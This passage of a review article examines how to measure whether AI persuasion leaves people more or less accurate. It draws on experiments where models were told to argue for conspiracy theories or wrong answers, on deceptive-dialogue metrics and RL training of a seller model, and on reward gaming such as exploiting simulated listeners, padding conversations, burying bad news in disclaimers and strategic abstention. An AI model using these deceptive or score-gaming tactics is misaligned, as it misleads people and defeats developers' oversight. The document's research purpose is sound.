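In January 2026, Costello and colleagues published three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant discussed their chosen theory by text with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for about five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated the theory before and after the discussion on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Their initial ratings averaged about 55. The table shows the average change in points.

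| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and the fall in belief were about the same size, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. A measure of influence would therefore give the model nearly the same score in either role. But about 91% of the theories were false, so the model mostly made people less accurate when it raised their belief and more accurate when it lowered it.

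Participants' own ratings of the conversation would have been a misleading measure of whether it had informed or deceived them. In the first experiment, they rated the model's arguments 4.1 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.8 when it argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more after the conversations that promoted conspiracies.

Costello and colleagues later added a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points under the same instruction because it usually argued against the theory. GPT-5.2 would fail a test of how well models persuade people of an assigned position, but it did best of the four under that instruction when measured by the accuracy of people's beliefs.

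In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions on general knowledge and near-term forecasts. One group worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who could earn a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer.

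| Persuader | Correct when steered right | Correct when steered wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, so Claude had more influence. Yet people who talked to Claude were no more accurate overall than people who worked alone, who got 70.2% right, because its misleading advice lowered accuracy slightly more than its good advice raised it. A second experiment, with 559 people, found a similar pattern for another model, DeepSeek v3. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion.

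### Learning whom to trust

In real life, nobody tells people whether an adviser is trying to help, but people could protect themselves by learning from experience which advisers to believe. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people do this, with 1,057 participants. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the adviser argued against whatever the participant had answered.

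In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so both kinds of adviser were arguing for a false answer. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
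| Participants never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since it comes from only 97 people. The result was the same in the second experiment for questions participants were unsure about, where the success rates were 90% and 89%.

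With feedback, people learned how much to trust each adviser, but this made them more vulnerable to a reliable adviser's first falsehood. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable and may well make people more accurate over all five questions, but it made them less accurate on the fifth. A study that measured only how much people trusted each adviser would have recorded successful learning and missed this loss of accuracy.

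People's ratings of an adviser can also differ from how often they follow its advice. In the first experiment, participants who had seen an adviser get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still accepted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found some learning without feedback. With each of the ten questions, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude. One likely reason is that many of the questions were easy enough for people to notice Claude's errors. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice. In the other experiments, half of the answers discussed in the first four conversations were wrong even though participants felt sure of them, so participants could not reliably judge the adviser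 from what they thought they knew.

This limits what we can learn about real audiences from scores for a calibrated receiver. People can learn how far to trust an adviser's statements only by finding out the truth often enough, and they tend to ask for advice about things they can't check.

### One result in bits

None of these experiments reports a change in log-loss, but the first experiment with the always-right and always-wrong advisers includes enough detail to estimate one. It had 123 participants, some of whom had an adviser that was right half the time. Each participant was unsure about their fifth question, and the adviser, GPT-4.5, argued for the true answer in about half of the conversations.

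| | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the right answer | 51% | 47% |
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 21% | 76% |
| The same confidence as a probability | 0.605 | 0.88 |
| Approximate log-loss | 1.03 bits | 1.71 bits |

The estimate assumes that everyone had the average confidence. Before the conversation, 51% of participants then gave the true answer a probability of 0.605, and the other 49% gave it 0.395. Afterwards, 47% gave it 0.88 and 53% gave it 0.12. The average log-loss before is

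$$-0.51 \log_2 0.605 - 0.49 \log_2 0.395 = 1.03$$

and the same calculation with the later figures gives 1.71. The average accuracy gain is therefore about −0.68 bits.

The percentage of correct answers fell by only 4 points, so it doesn't reflect nearly all of this loss. Participants started out aware that they didn't know the answers, and finished fairly sure of answers that were wrong more than half the time. If the percentage had stayed at 51% and only their confidence had risen, they would still have lost 0.57 bits.

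The true figure could be smaller if people who ended up right were more confident than those who ended up wrong. If their average confidence was 94% and 60% respectively, which still gives an overall average of about 76%, the loss would be 0.22 bits. The individual answers would show whether confidence differed in this way. Also, unpaid participants who moved the slider to 76% might not have bet on their answers at matching odds.

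Liu and colleagues' data show the same unfounded confidence on a larger scale. People who took the quiz alone had an average confidence of 66.5%, compared with 78.9% for those who talked to Claude and 75.3% for those who talked to a human persuader. Talking to either one made people more confident, but neither group was more accurate overall than the people who worked alone. Confidence was still correlated with accuracy in every group.

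Average ratings lose different information. Similar changes in points can be quite different changes in bits. If we read the slider in Costello and colleagues' first experiment as a probability, and the theory is false, then someone who moves by the average amount after hearing the case for it lowers the probability they give the truth from 0.45 to 0.31 and loses 0.53 bits. Someone who moves by the average amount in the other direction goes from 0.45 to 0.57 and gains 0.34 bits.

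The average also doesn't show how the changes were distributed. One participant's rating of the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, a loss of 5.67 bits. If 27% of people changed their rating by that much and everyone else's stayed the same, the average rating would rise by about 14 points, as it did in the experiment. The average loss would be about 1.5 bits, nearly three times what it would be if everyone's rating had risen by the same amount. Anyone publishing such an experiment should therefore release each person's before and after answers, or at least the average change in log-loss.

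### Whether the truth is more persuasive

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive AI would on balance make people better informed. The three sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether true claims have this advantage, partly because they measure persuasion differently and include different questions and people.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. This difference may not reflect an advantage for falsehood, because people who got 70.2% right on their own could improve by at most about 30 points but get worse by as much as 70.

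Odds are a fairer comparison because they don't have this ceiling, and by that measure truth and falsehood were about equally persuasive. People working alone had 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Truthful persuasion by Claude roughly doubled this to 4.7, and deceptive persuasion roughly halved it to 1.2. Truthful human persuaders raised the odds by a factor of 1.5, and deceptive ones lowered them by a factor of 1.4.

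The choice of questions can even reverse whether truthful or deceptive persuasion appears to have the larger effect in percentage points. When Liu and colleagues included all their questions, Claude's deceptive persuasion had the larger effect. They then repeated the analysis on the same conversations without the 12 questions that more than 90% of people working alone had answered correctly. In this analysis, Claude's truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 15.3 points, while its deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9.

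*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* has the most direct evidence that arguing for the truth can help. It pools 677 conversations, drawn from all four of its experiments, in which a language model disagreed with the participant. The models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. One of the experiments showed a slight edge for false answers, but this could be due to chance.

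This advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident beforehand and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confident people were hard to persuade when they were right, but only a little harder to persuade than unsure people when they were wrong.

That helps to explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage for truth in their first two experiments, which recruited only people with ratings between 25 and 75. On the other confidence scale, nobody in that range has a confidence above 50%, so we would expect an advantage of about 1 point. If this explanation is right, the truth protects people who already have good reasons for a correct belief, but does little for those who are undecided. The explanation needs a direct test, because the link with confidence comes from an exploratory analysis of different questions.

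The advantage may also come from the models rather than the truth. Models sometimes gave up when arguing for a falsehood. Without the 12 conversations in which this happened, the overall advantage was statistically uncertain, although the link with confidence remained. A model might also argue better for the answer it would give if asked neutrally, which in these experiments was usually the true one. If so, the truth would have no advantage on questions the model gets wrong.

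Human persuaders had more trouble with falsehoods than GPT-5 did. In the fourth experiment's final conversations, humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Skilled persuaders may be better at making false claims sound plausible. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink as models improve.

Requiring a persuader to make only accurate claims can give truth an advantage. In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, this instruction cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points when the model was told to promote a theory, but left the fall at 11.0 points when it was told to argue against one. The rise shrank partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, sometimes arguing against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those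 conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently because it used true facts misleadingly. Requiring each claim to be accurate therefore reduces the harm, but researchers have to measure listeners' beliefs to find out how much remains.

The case against a theory also showed some signs of an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more after hearing the case against their theory, compared with 8% after hearing the case for it. In the fourth, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against a theory changed what people were willing to post much more than hearing the case for it did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about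 what they privately half believe.

### Whether the change lasts

All three sets of experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation. If the effects of true and false arguments fade at different rates, results that look equal straight afterwards could differ a month later. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Measuring how long a false belief lasts is harder, because the experimenter would have to leave people misinformed in the meantime.

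Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and then had another copy of the model rebut the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to about 6 points below where it had started. So the new beliefs weren't hard to correct, at least when the correction came at once, covered every false claim and followed a warning about the first conversation. People who pick up a false belief outside a laboratory seldom get a correction like that.

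Experimenters could study fading more safely with harmless trivia, if participants agreed in advance to wait a week for the right answers. Gains add up over the week just as they do over a conversation. Suppose someone's probability for the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during the conversation and recovers to 0.3 a week later. The person lost 2.32 bits during the conversation and regained 1.58 over the week, for a net loss of 0.74 bits. The control group must also answer the follow-up, since people may look up the answers or hear them elsewhere during the week.

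## Scoring and training language models

Training a language model can take many thousands of conversations, and asking people what they believe before and after each one would be impractical. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model play the listener. They can then reward the first model for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs.

### A seller, a buyer and five facts

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scores and trains models this way. In its main task, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to come and see a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and whether there is a garage, a basement and a backyard. The buyer wants only some of these features. In each of up to ten turns, the seller can tell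 the truth about a feature, lie about it or not mention it. In the other three tasks, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide up books, hats and balls.

After each of the seller's turns, a language model guesses what the buyer now believes about each feature, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let $\phi_i$ be the true value of feature $i$, $b_i^t$ the buyer's belief about it after the seller's $t$-th utterance, $b_i^0$ the belief beforehand, and $n$ the number of utterances. Then

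$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^n| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^0|\right)$$

This is positive when the buyer ends up further from the truth, so it has the opposite sign to the accuracy gain. The baseline is the prior, and the beliefs between the prior and the buyer's final belief cancel out.

An earlier measure by some of the same researchers, deceptive regret, adds up every change of belief:

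$$\text{deceptive regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_i |b_i^t - b_i^{t-1}|$$

It has the same flaw as divergence from prior to posterior, since it counts a corrected mistake as much as a new one. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate this with an honest seller whose house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but no garage or basement. The buyer starts by assuming that the house has all five features.

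| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Buyer at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The buyer goes from two errors to none over three updates, so belief misalignment is −0.67. Deceptive regret is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. It usually ranges from 0 to 2.5 in this task, so a seller who told the truth throughout looks highly deceptive by that measure.

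The table also shows how noisy the readings are. The seller's first reply didn't mention a backyard, yet the buyer's recorded belief in one disappears. The next reply was about the basement and the backyard, yet the recorded belief in a quiet neighbourhood disappears, then returns at the end. Three of the six changes that deceptive regret counts aren't explained by what the seller had just said. Errors that are later reversed cancel out in belief misalignment but add to deceptive regret, so belief misalignment has an advantage unrelated to knowing the truth.

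### Agreement with human ratings

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). They then compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |
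| Deceptive regret | size of the listener's belief changes in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | share of utterances that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | share of utterances that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | a judge model's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment's lead of 0.05 over deceptive regret is too small to trust. If we treat the 60 conversations as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and from 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both measures come from the same conversations and probably rise and fall together, which makes a difference easier to detect. Even so, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance unless the two measures correlate at about 0.95 or more. Belief misalignment's lead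 of 0.20 over the judge's deception rating is more convincing.

These results are some evidence that looking at the listener's beliefs works better than asking a judge to rate each sentence, but they don't show that it helps to know whether those beliefs moved towards the truth. Deceptive regret may have done well because most of the large changes in belief in these conversations were for the worse. A better test would include many sellers like the honest one above, who change a buyer's mind by correcting mistakes. The raters judged how deceptive the speaker was, so a correct measure of accuracy could differ from their ratings when a speaker misleads someone by honest mistake.

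### An average with an unclear zero

Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled belief misalignment to run from 0 to 1. Eight models that were not instructed to deceive averaged 0.41 over the four tasks, and the researchers conclude that language models deceive to a significant degree by default. The project page, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models*, describes models trained with human feedback as up to "43% away from the truth on average".

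This reading is correct only if zero on the new scale means that the speaker did no harm. The appendix rewrites the formula as a sum over utterances but doesn't explain the rescaling. It says raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers turned −1 into 0 and 0.5 into 1, a seller who didn't change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score 0.67. A score of 0.41 would correspond to a raw score of about −0.39, so the average seller would have made the buyer's beliefs more accurate. If they used the theoretical limits, which are symmetric around zero, no change would score 0.5 and 0.41 would still be an improvement.

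The average would show harm if the researchers had set all negative scores to zero, or had measured how far the listener's final beliefs were from the truth. They score one of their examples the second way: a customer who asks about a laptop ends up wrong about three of its five features, and the score is 0.6, with nothing subtracted for the customer's initial beliefs.

The other headline figure, deception in about 26% of dialogue turns, matches the average deception count over the four tasks. That count comes from a judge model's assessment of each utterance, so the figure doesn't seem to be based on listeners' beliefs.

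The rescaling matters less for comparisons within a task. Abdulhai and colleagues provide a useful check of this kind by running each model with no special instruction, with an instruction to lie, and with an instruction to be honest. A good measure of deception should be much higher when models are told to lie. The published scores, averaged over the models, are as follows.

| Task | No instruction | Told to lie | Told to be honest |
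|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Charity | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Dividing items | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The last row leaves out GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has no score for the honest version. Models told to lie scored no higher than models told to be honest, except in the charity task, where they scored higher by a trivial amount. In the house task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 0.47 when told to lie to the buyer and 0.75 when told to be honest.

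Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may have added so many caveats that they confused the listener. Another possible explanation is that the measurements of the listener's beliefs are too noisy to show the difference. If the judge's falsehood count also stayed the same under the two instructions, the models probably ignored them. If the count rose sharply when the models were told to lie, the problem would be in how belief was measured.

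### Guessing what a simulated listener believes

Two more of the appendix's examples suggest that the readings are a large part of the problem. In one, the patient starts out right about five ways to boost energy, including giving up carbohydrates, which works in this invented case. After the nutritionist gives a hedged answer about carbohydrates, the patient thinks that giving them up doesn't help, and belief misalignment is 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score to the hedged answer.

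The recorded belief about carbohydrates changed after the nutritionist's first reply, which was only about protein. Carbohydrates didn't come up until three replies later. The beliefs recorded after the first reply are also identical to the list of what the patient would like to do, so the model inferring the beliefs may have confused what the patient wanted with what the patient thought was true.

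In the other example, a charity worker doesn't mention that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues present the score of 0.25 as detecting deception by omission. But the donor is recorded as believing from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so that belief adds nothing to the change. The score rose because the donor supposedly stopped believing in the charity's plan for a community kitchen, which the worker had described in almost every message, and came to believe, wrongly, that the charity had high administrative costs. A sales pitch is unlikely to have either effect. An omission that leaves an old mistake in place scores zero against the prior, however accurately the beliefs are measured, so detecting it requires the best-signal baseline.

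Questioning the listener itself would be more direct. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a tool called MafiaScope that does this for AI agents playing Mafia, a game in which some players hide their roles. After every public statement, the tool asks each agent what role it thinks each player has, and compares the answers with the real roles. It asks in a copy of the conversation, so the answers can't affect the game. One could similarly ask a copy of the buyer for the probability of each feature of the house, and repeat the question several times to see how much the answers vary.

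### How absolute distance rewards certainty

Even with perfect readings, absolute distance would be a poor measure when the speaker is unsure of the facts, because it is not a proper score. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the neighbourhood is quiet. If the buyer's probability is $b$, the expected distance from the truth is

$$0.7(1-b) + 0.3b = 0.7 - 0.4b$$

The expected distance keeps falling as $b$ rises to 1. It is 0.42 for a buyer who believes 70% and 0.30 for one who is certain. So a seller trained to minimise the distance should learn to present every likely fact as certain. The expected squared distance, which the Brier score uses, is smallest at the honest 70%.

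In the house task, the seller knows every feature for sure, so this temptation doesn't arise. The readings are also either 0 or 1, which makes absolute and squared distance equal. Exaggerating from 70% to 100% therefore doesn't change the score, because both beliefs count as 1. The problem would become serious if someone used absolute distance with graded beliefs to train a medical or financial adviser.

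With absolute distance, a small gain on one fact can also cancel a large loss on another. Suppose the buyer gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 on two features, and the seller changes these to 0.95 and 0.1. The total distance falls from 1 to 0.95, a slight improvement. But the accuracy gain is 0.93 − 2.32, or about −1.4 bits, because the buyer is now nearly certain of something false.

Training with a proper score is feasible. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) does so for agents that search for a hidden target and state which targets they still think possible. If an agent names a set of $N$ targets, and the evidence gives a probability of $p$ that the real one is among them, the score is

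$$-p \ln N - m(1-p)$$

where $m$ is a large fixed penalty for ruling out the truth. Suppose the evidence leaves three of 16 targets equally likely, and $m$ is 50. Naming exactly those three scores −1.10, naming all 16 scores −2.77, and naming only two of the three scores −17.1. Vagueness therefore costs a little and false certainty costs a lot, but never an infinite amount. This reward applies to an agent's own beliefs, but one could score a listener's beliefs in the same way.

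### Training the seller

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal in the house task. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 dialogues and tested it on another 2,400. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes higher-reward replies more likely, gave the best result. They also tried KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, and supervised training, which imitates existing dialogues.

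| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for low misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, for low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Compared with the instruction-tuned model, PPO reduced misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, which Abdulhai and colleagues report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage only makes sense if a score of zero means no deception. If zero change scores 0.67, the ordinary seller was already removing about 0.27 of the buyer's errors per utterance, and the trained one removed about 0.84. Training would still have improved the seller a lot, but by making it more informative rather than by stopping it from deceiving. Shorter conversations could also explain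 part of the improvement, because the formula divides by the number of utterances.

Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as no significant sacrifice. Rewards vary widely between dialogues, but with thousands of test dialogues, a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance. The model trained with KTO for task reward alone also scored 0.40, so the reinforcement training itself, rather than the greater honesty, may have made the sellers worse at the task. We would also expect some loss when sellers stop misleading people, since a buyer who wants a garage has no reason to visit a house without one. Supervised training on filtered dialogues cut misalignment almost in half compared with the instruction-tuned model and left task reward practically unchanged, which may be the more useful result for a company that wants honest sales assistants.

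The test used the same kind of simulated buyer as the training. Human raters helped choose the measure, but Abdulhai and colleagues don't report any human ratings of the trained seller or any effect on people's beliefs. So the training changed what the simulated buyer appears to believe, but its effect on a human buyer is unknown.

### Later benchmarks

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than current ones. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how often today's models mislead people, although the problems with the measure would affect any model.

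Mirakhor (2026) has since applied belief-based measures to 21 families of language models, using AmongUs-X, which is based on the game Among Us. The aim was to find out whether the models deceive each other or win in other ways. Winning is a poor measure of deception in such games, because an impostor can win without anyone believing what it says. Mirakhor therefore asked the agents what they believed at fixed points during the game's meetings, across more than 8,700 games.

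Other benchmarks assess the speaker instead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) measures how far a model's statements differ from its own beliefs. For most of the 16 models tested, this gap grew as the tasks got harder, and greater capacity didn't always reduce it. The score is evidence about whether a speaker expects to mislead, but it doesn't measure whether anyone ends up with less accurate beliefs.

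*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) relies on speakers' reports of their own honesty in the game Werewolf. Villagers have no secret role to protect, yet they labelled 107 of their 150 statements (71%) as deceptive. Werewolves, who have to lie to survive, labelled 76% of theirs that way. Many of the villagers' "deceptions" were only hedges or cautious omissions. A low score for detecting deception could therefore mean that listeners were fooled, or that they correctly trusted honest players who had judged their own statements too harshly. Comparing listeners' beliefs with the players' real roles would avoid this ambiguity.

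### What a penalty for misleading does in theory

Suppose the measure worked perfectly and a developer penalised a model whenever it misled its listener. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses a sender who faces this penalty and a separate one for literally false statements. Its results apply to any sender who wants the receiver to believe a value is higher than it is, such as a manager reporting to investors.

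The sender has information $s$ about the state $\theta$ and sends a report $r$. The receiver then expects the state to be $P(r)$. Language is imperfect, so the literally correct report is not $s$ but $s + x$, where $x$ is a distortion that the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. For example, accounting rules might force a healthy company to report a loss. The sender's utility is

$$u = P(r) - \frac{c}{2}(r - s - x)^2 - \frac{e}{2}\big(P(r) - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]\big)^2$$

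The sender gains when the receiver's belief is high, but incurs a lying cost with weight $c$ for departing from the literally correct report and a deception cost with weight $e$ for leaving the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's own.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the receiver's belief is a straight-line function of the report, $P(r) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r$. The slope $\beta_1$ is the belief sensitivity, or how strongly the receiver reacts to the report. The sender raises the report until the benefit of going slightly higher equals the extra cost:

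$$\beta_1 = c(r - s - x) + e\beta_1\big(P(r) - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]\big)$$

The receiver knows that the sender does this and uses Bayes' theorem to work out what each report implies. Both conditions hold only if

$$-e\beta_1^2 + (e\lambda - c\Delta)\beta_1 + c = 0$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how well the sender knows the state and equals 1 if the sender knows it exactly. $\Delta$ is the variance of literally correct reports divided by the variance of the state.

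In an example with $\lambda = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and a lying cost of 1, the distortion varies as much as the state does. Without a deception cost, the equation becomes $-2\beta_1 + 1 = 0$, and the sensitivity is 0.50. With a deception cost of 1, the equation becomes $\beta_1^2 + \beta_1 - 1 = 0$, and the sensitivity is its positive solution, 0.62. With a deception cost of 10, the sensitivity is 0.91.

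The table adds the average exaggeration, which is $\beta_1/c$ if the distortion averages zero. Its last column converts the receiver's remaining uncertainty into the average accuracy gain, assuming the state has variance 1.

| Lying cost | Deception cost | Belief sensitivity | Average exaggeration | Remaining variance | Average accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 bits |
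| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.93 bits |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 3.34 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.54 bits |

A higher penalty for deception makes the reports both more informative and more exaggerated. The sender removes most of the distortion that would mislead the receiver. The receiver then responds more strongly to the report, so the sender gains more from each extra bit of exaggeration. This exaggeration is predictable, so the receiver subtracts it and isn't misled.

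The last row shows the effect of punishing literal untruth instead. The exaggeration almost disappears, but the sender sticks to the literally correct report and passes on most of the distortion. The receiver learns little more than with no deception cost. This is a reason not to rely only on a rule that a model's claims must be literally accurate.

The lying cost is still needed. As it approaches zero while the deception cost stays the same, the report comes to reveal everything the sender knows, but the exaggeration and the sender's penalties grow without limit. At exactly zero, nothing ties the report to its usual meaning, and the receiver learns nothing in this type of equilibrium. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, among penalties that make the report almost fully informative, the sender does best with a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost. An extra penalty for reports that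 are both untrue and misleading can bring the sender's expected penalties close to zero.

The results depend heavily on the receiver knowing how much the sender exaggerates. The buyer in the house task is more trusting, since its instructions don't tell it to suspect the seller. Suppose the receiver in the example also takes every report at face value, so that $P(r) = r$. The average exaggeration is then $1/(1+e)$, which falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.09 as the deception penalty $e$ rises from 0 to 1 to 10. With an experienced receiver, the same penalty increases exaggeration.

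Training a model against a fixed, trusting listener should therefore reduce exaggeration. Exaggeration could return if the developer switches to a listener who has learned to discount the model's claims, because the model would then need stronger claims to produce the same belief. Those claims would mislead new listeners who haven't learned to discount them, so the developer should keep testing the model on trusting listeners too.

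### Gaming the score

A model trained to make a simulated listener answer correctly can learn to exploit that listener's mistakes. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* shows that language models learn to lie when the evaluator training them makes systematic errors. For example, a simulated buyer might believe that every house near a park is quiet. The seller of a quiet house could then score well by mentioning the park without stating the noise level, but human buyers would learn much less.

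*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker on a cooperative task in which it describes objects so that a listener can pick them out. When the researchers removed a penalty that kept the speaker close to its original behaviour, its reward rose late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens (words or parts of words) and its overall performance got worse. Of two machine listeners, one became very bad at finding the object as descriptions got longer, while the other coped well. Training a speaker with the first listener would reward short descriptions whether or not people found them helpful.

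Belief misalignment is averaged over utterances, so a seller can lower the score by padding the conversation. A seller who creates two false beliefs scores 0.5 over four utterances but only 0.2 over ten. Using the total change instead of the average would fix this. The score also covers only the five listed features, so the seller can mislead the buyer about the roof or the neighbours without affecting it.

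Misleading signals are harder to police when the listener infers one feature from another. Abdulhai and colleagues mention a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume that it also has many bedrooms. They left such connections out of their experiments because human raters would have found the results difficult to judge. A model trained to sell and penalized only for errors about the listed features could learn to mislead buyers through such inferences.

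A model might also say less. Under the original formula, telling the truth is better than silence, because correcting a buyer's mistakes gives a negative score, which is better than the zero for changing nothing. But if the developer penalised only positive scores, saying nothing would be as good as telling the truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that legal-reasoning models learned to game their reward by strategically abstaining. The researchers monitored this with a separate score that was not used in training, which gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale, a model that would be right less than half the time does better by not answering. Another of their monitoring scores was meant to detect text that merely looked like a lawyer's, but it depended almost entirely on length, so the monitoring needs checking too.

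A common defence is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually measured by the divergence between its next-word probabilities and the original model's. This penalty kept the speaker's descriptions from shrinking, and Abdulhai and colleagues also used a small one. It limits how far a model can exploit a listener, but it also limits how much the model can improve, and it does not show where the listener is wrong.

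Making the listener more realistic deals with the cause. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) does this for science news, where the aim is to write articles that readers learn from. The researchers first tested human readers and sorted them into five types by how much they knew, how often they answered "I don't know" and how much they improved after reading. The simulated readers follow the same mixture of types. Each one writes a short note of what it remembers from the article and answers the questions from the note alone, so it can't look up a detail that a person would have forgotten. The researchers then adjust the simulation to match the human answers as closely as possible, treating "I don't know" as a separate answer. This distinguishes ignorance from false belief, which the 0-or-1 readings in the house task couldn't do.

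A simulated listener that matches people on ordinary text may stop matching them once a model has trained against it for thousands of conversations. For instance, a language model reads every word of a long disclaimer, while many people skip it. A model acting as a seller could therefore learn to put bad news in the disclaimer, which would give the simulated buyer accurate beliefs but mislead the human buyer.

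Developers can catch this by measuring how much human listeners' accuracy improves in conversations with the model at several points during training. If the simulated gain keeps rising and the human gain doesn't, the model is probably overfitting to the simulated listener. Such tests are still uncommon. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which studies customer-service agents that deny people what they are owed, uses a fixed simulated customer and leaves human participants to future work. A few hundred human conversations at each stage would cost far less than using people throughout training, and the developer could also use these conversations to correct the simulated listener before continuing.

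## Scoring when the truth is unknown

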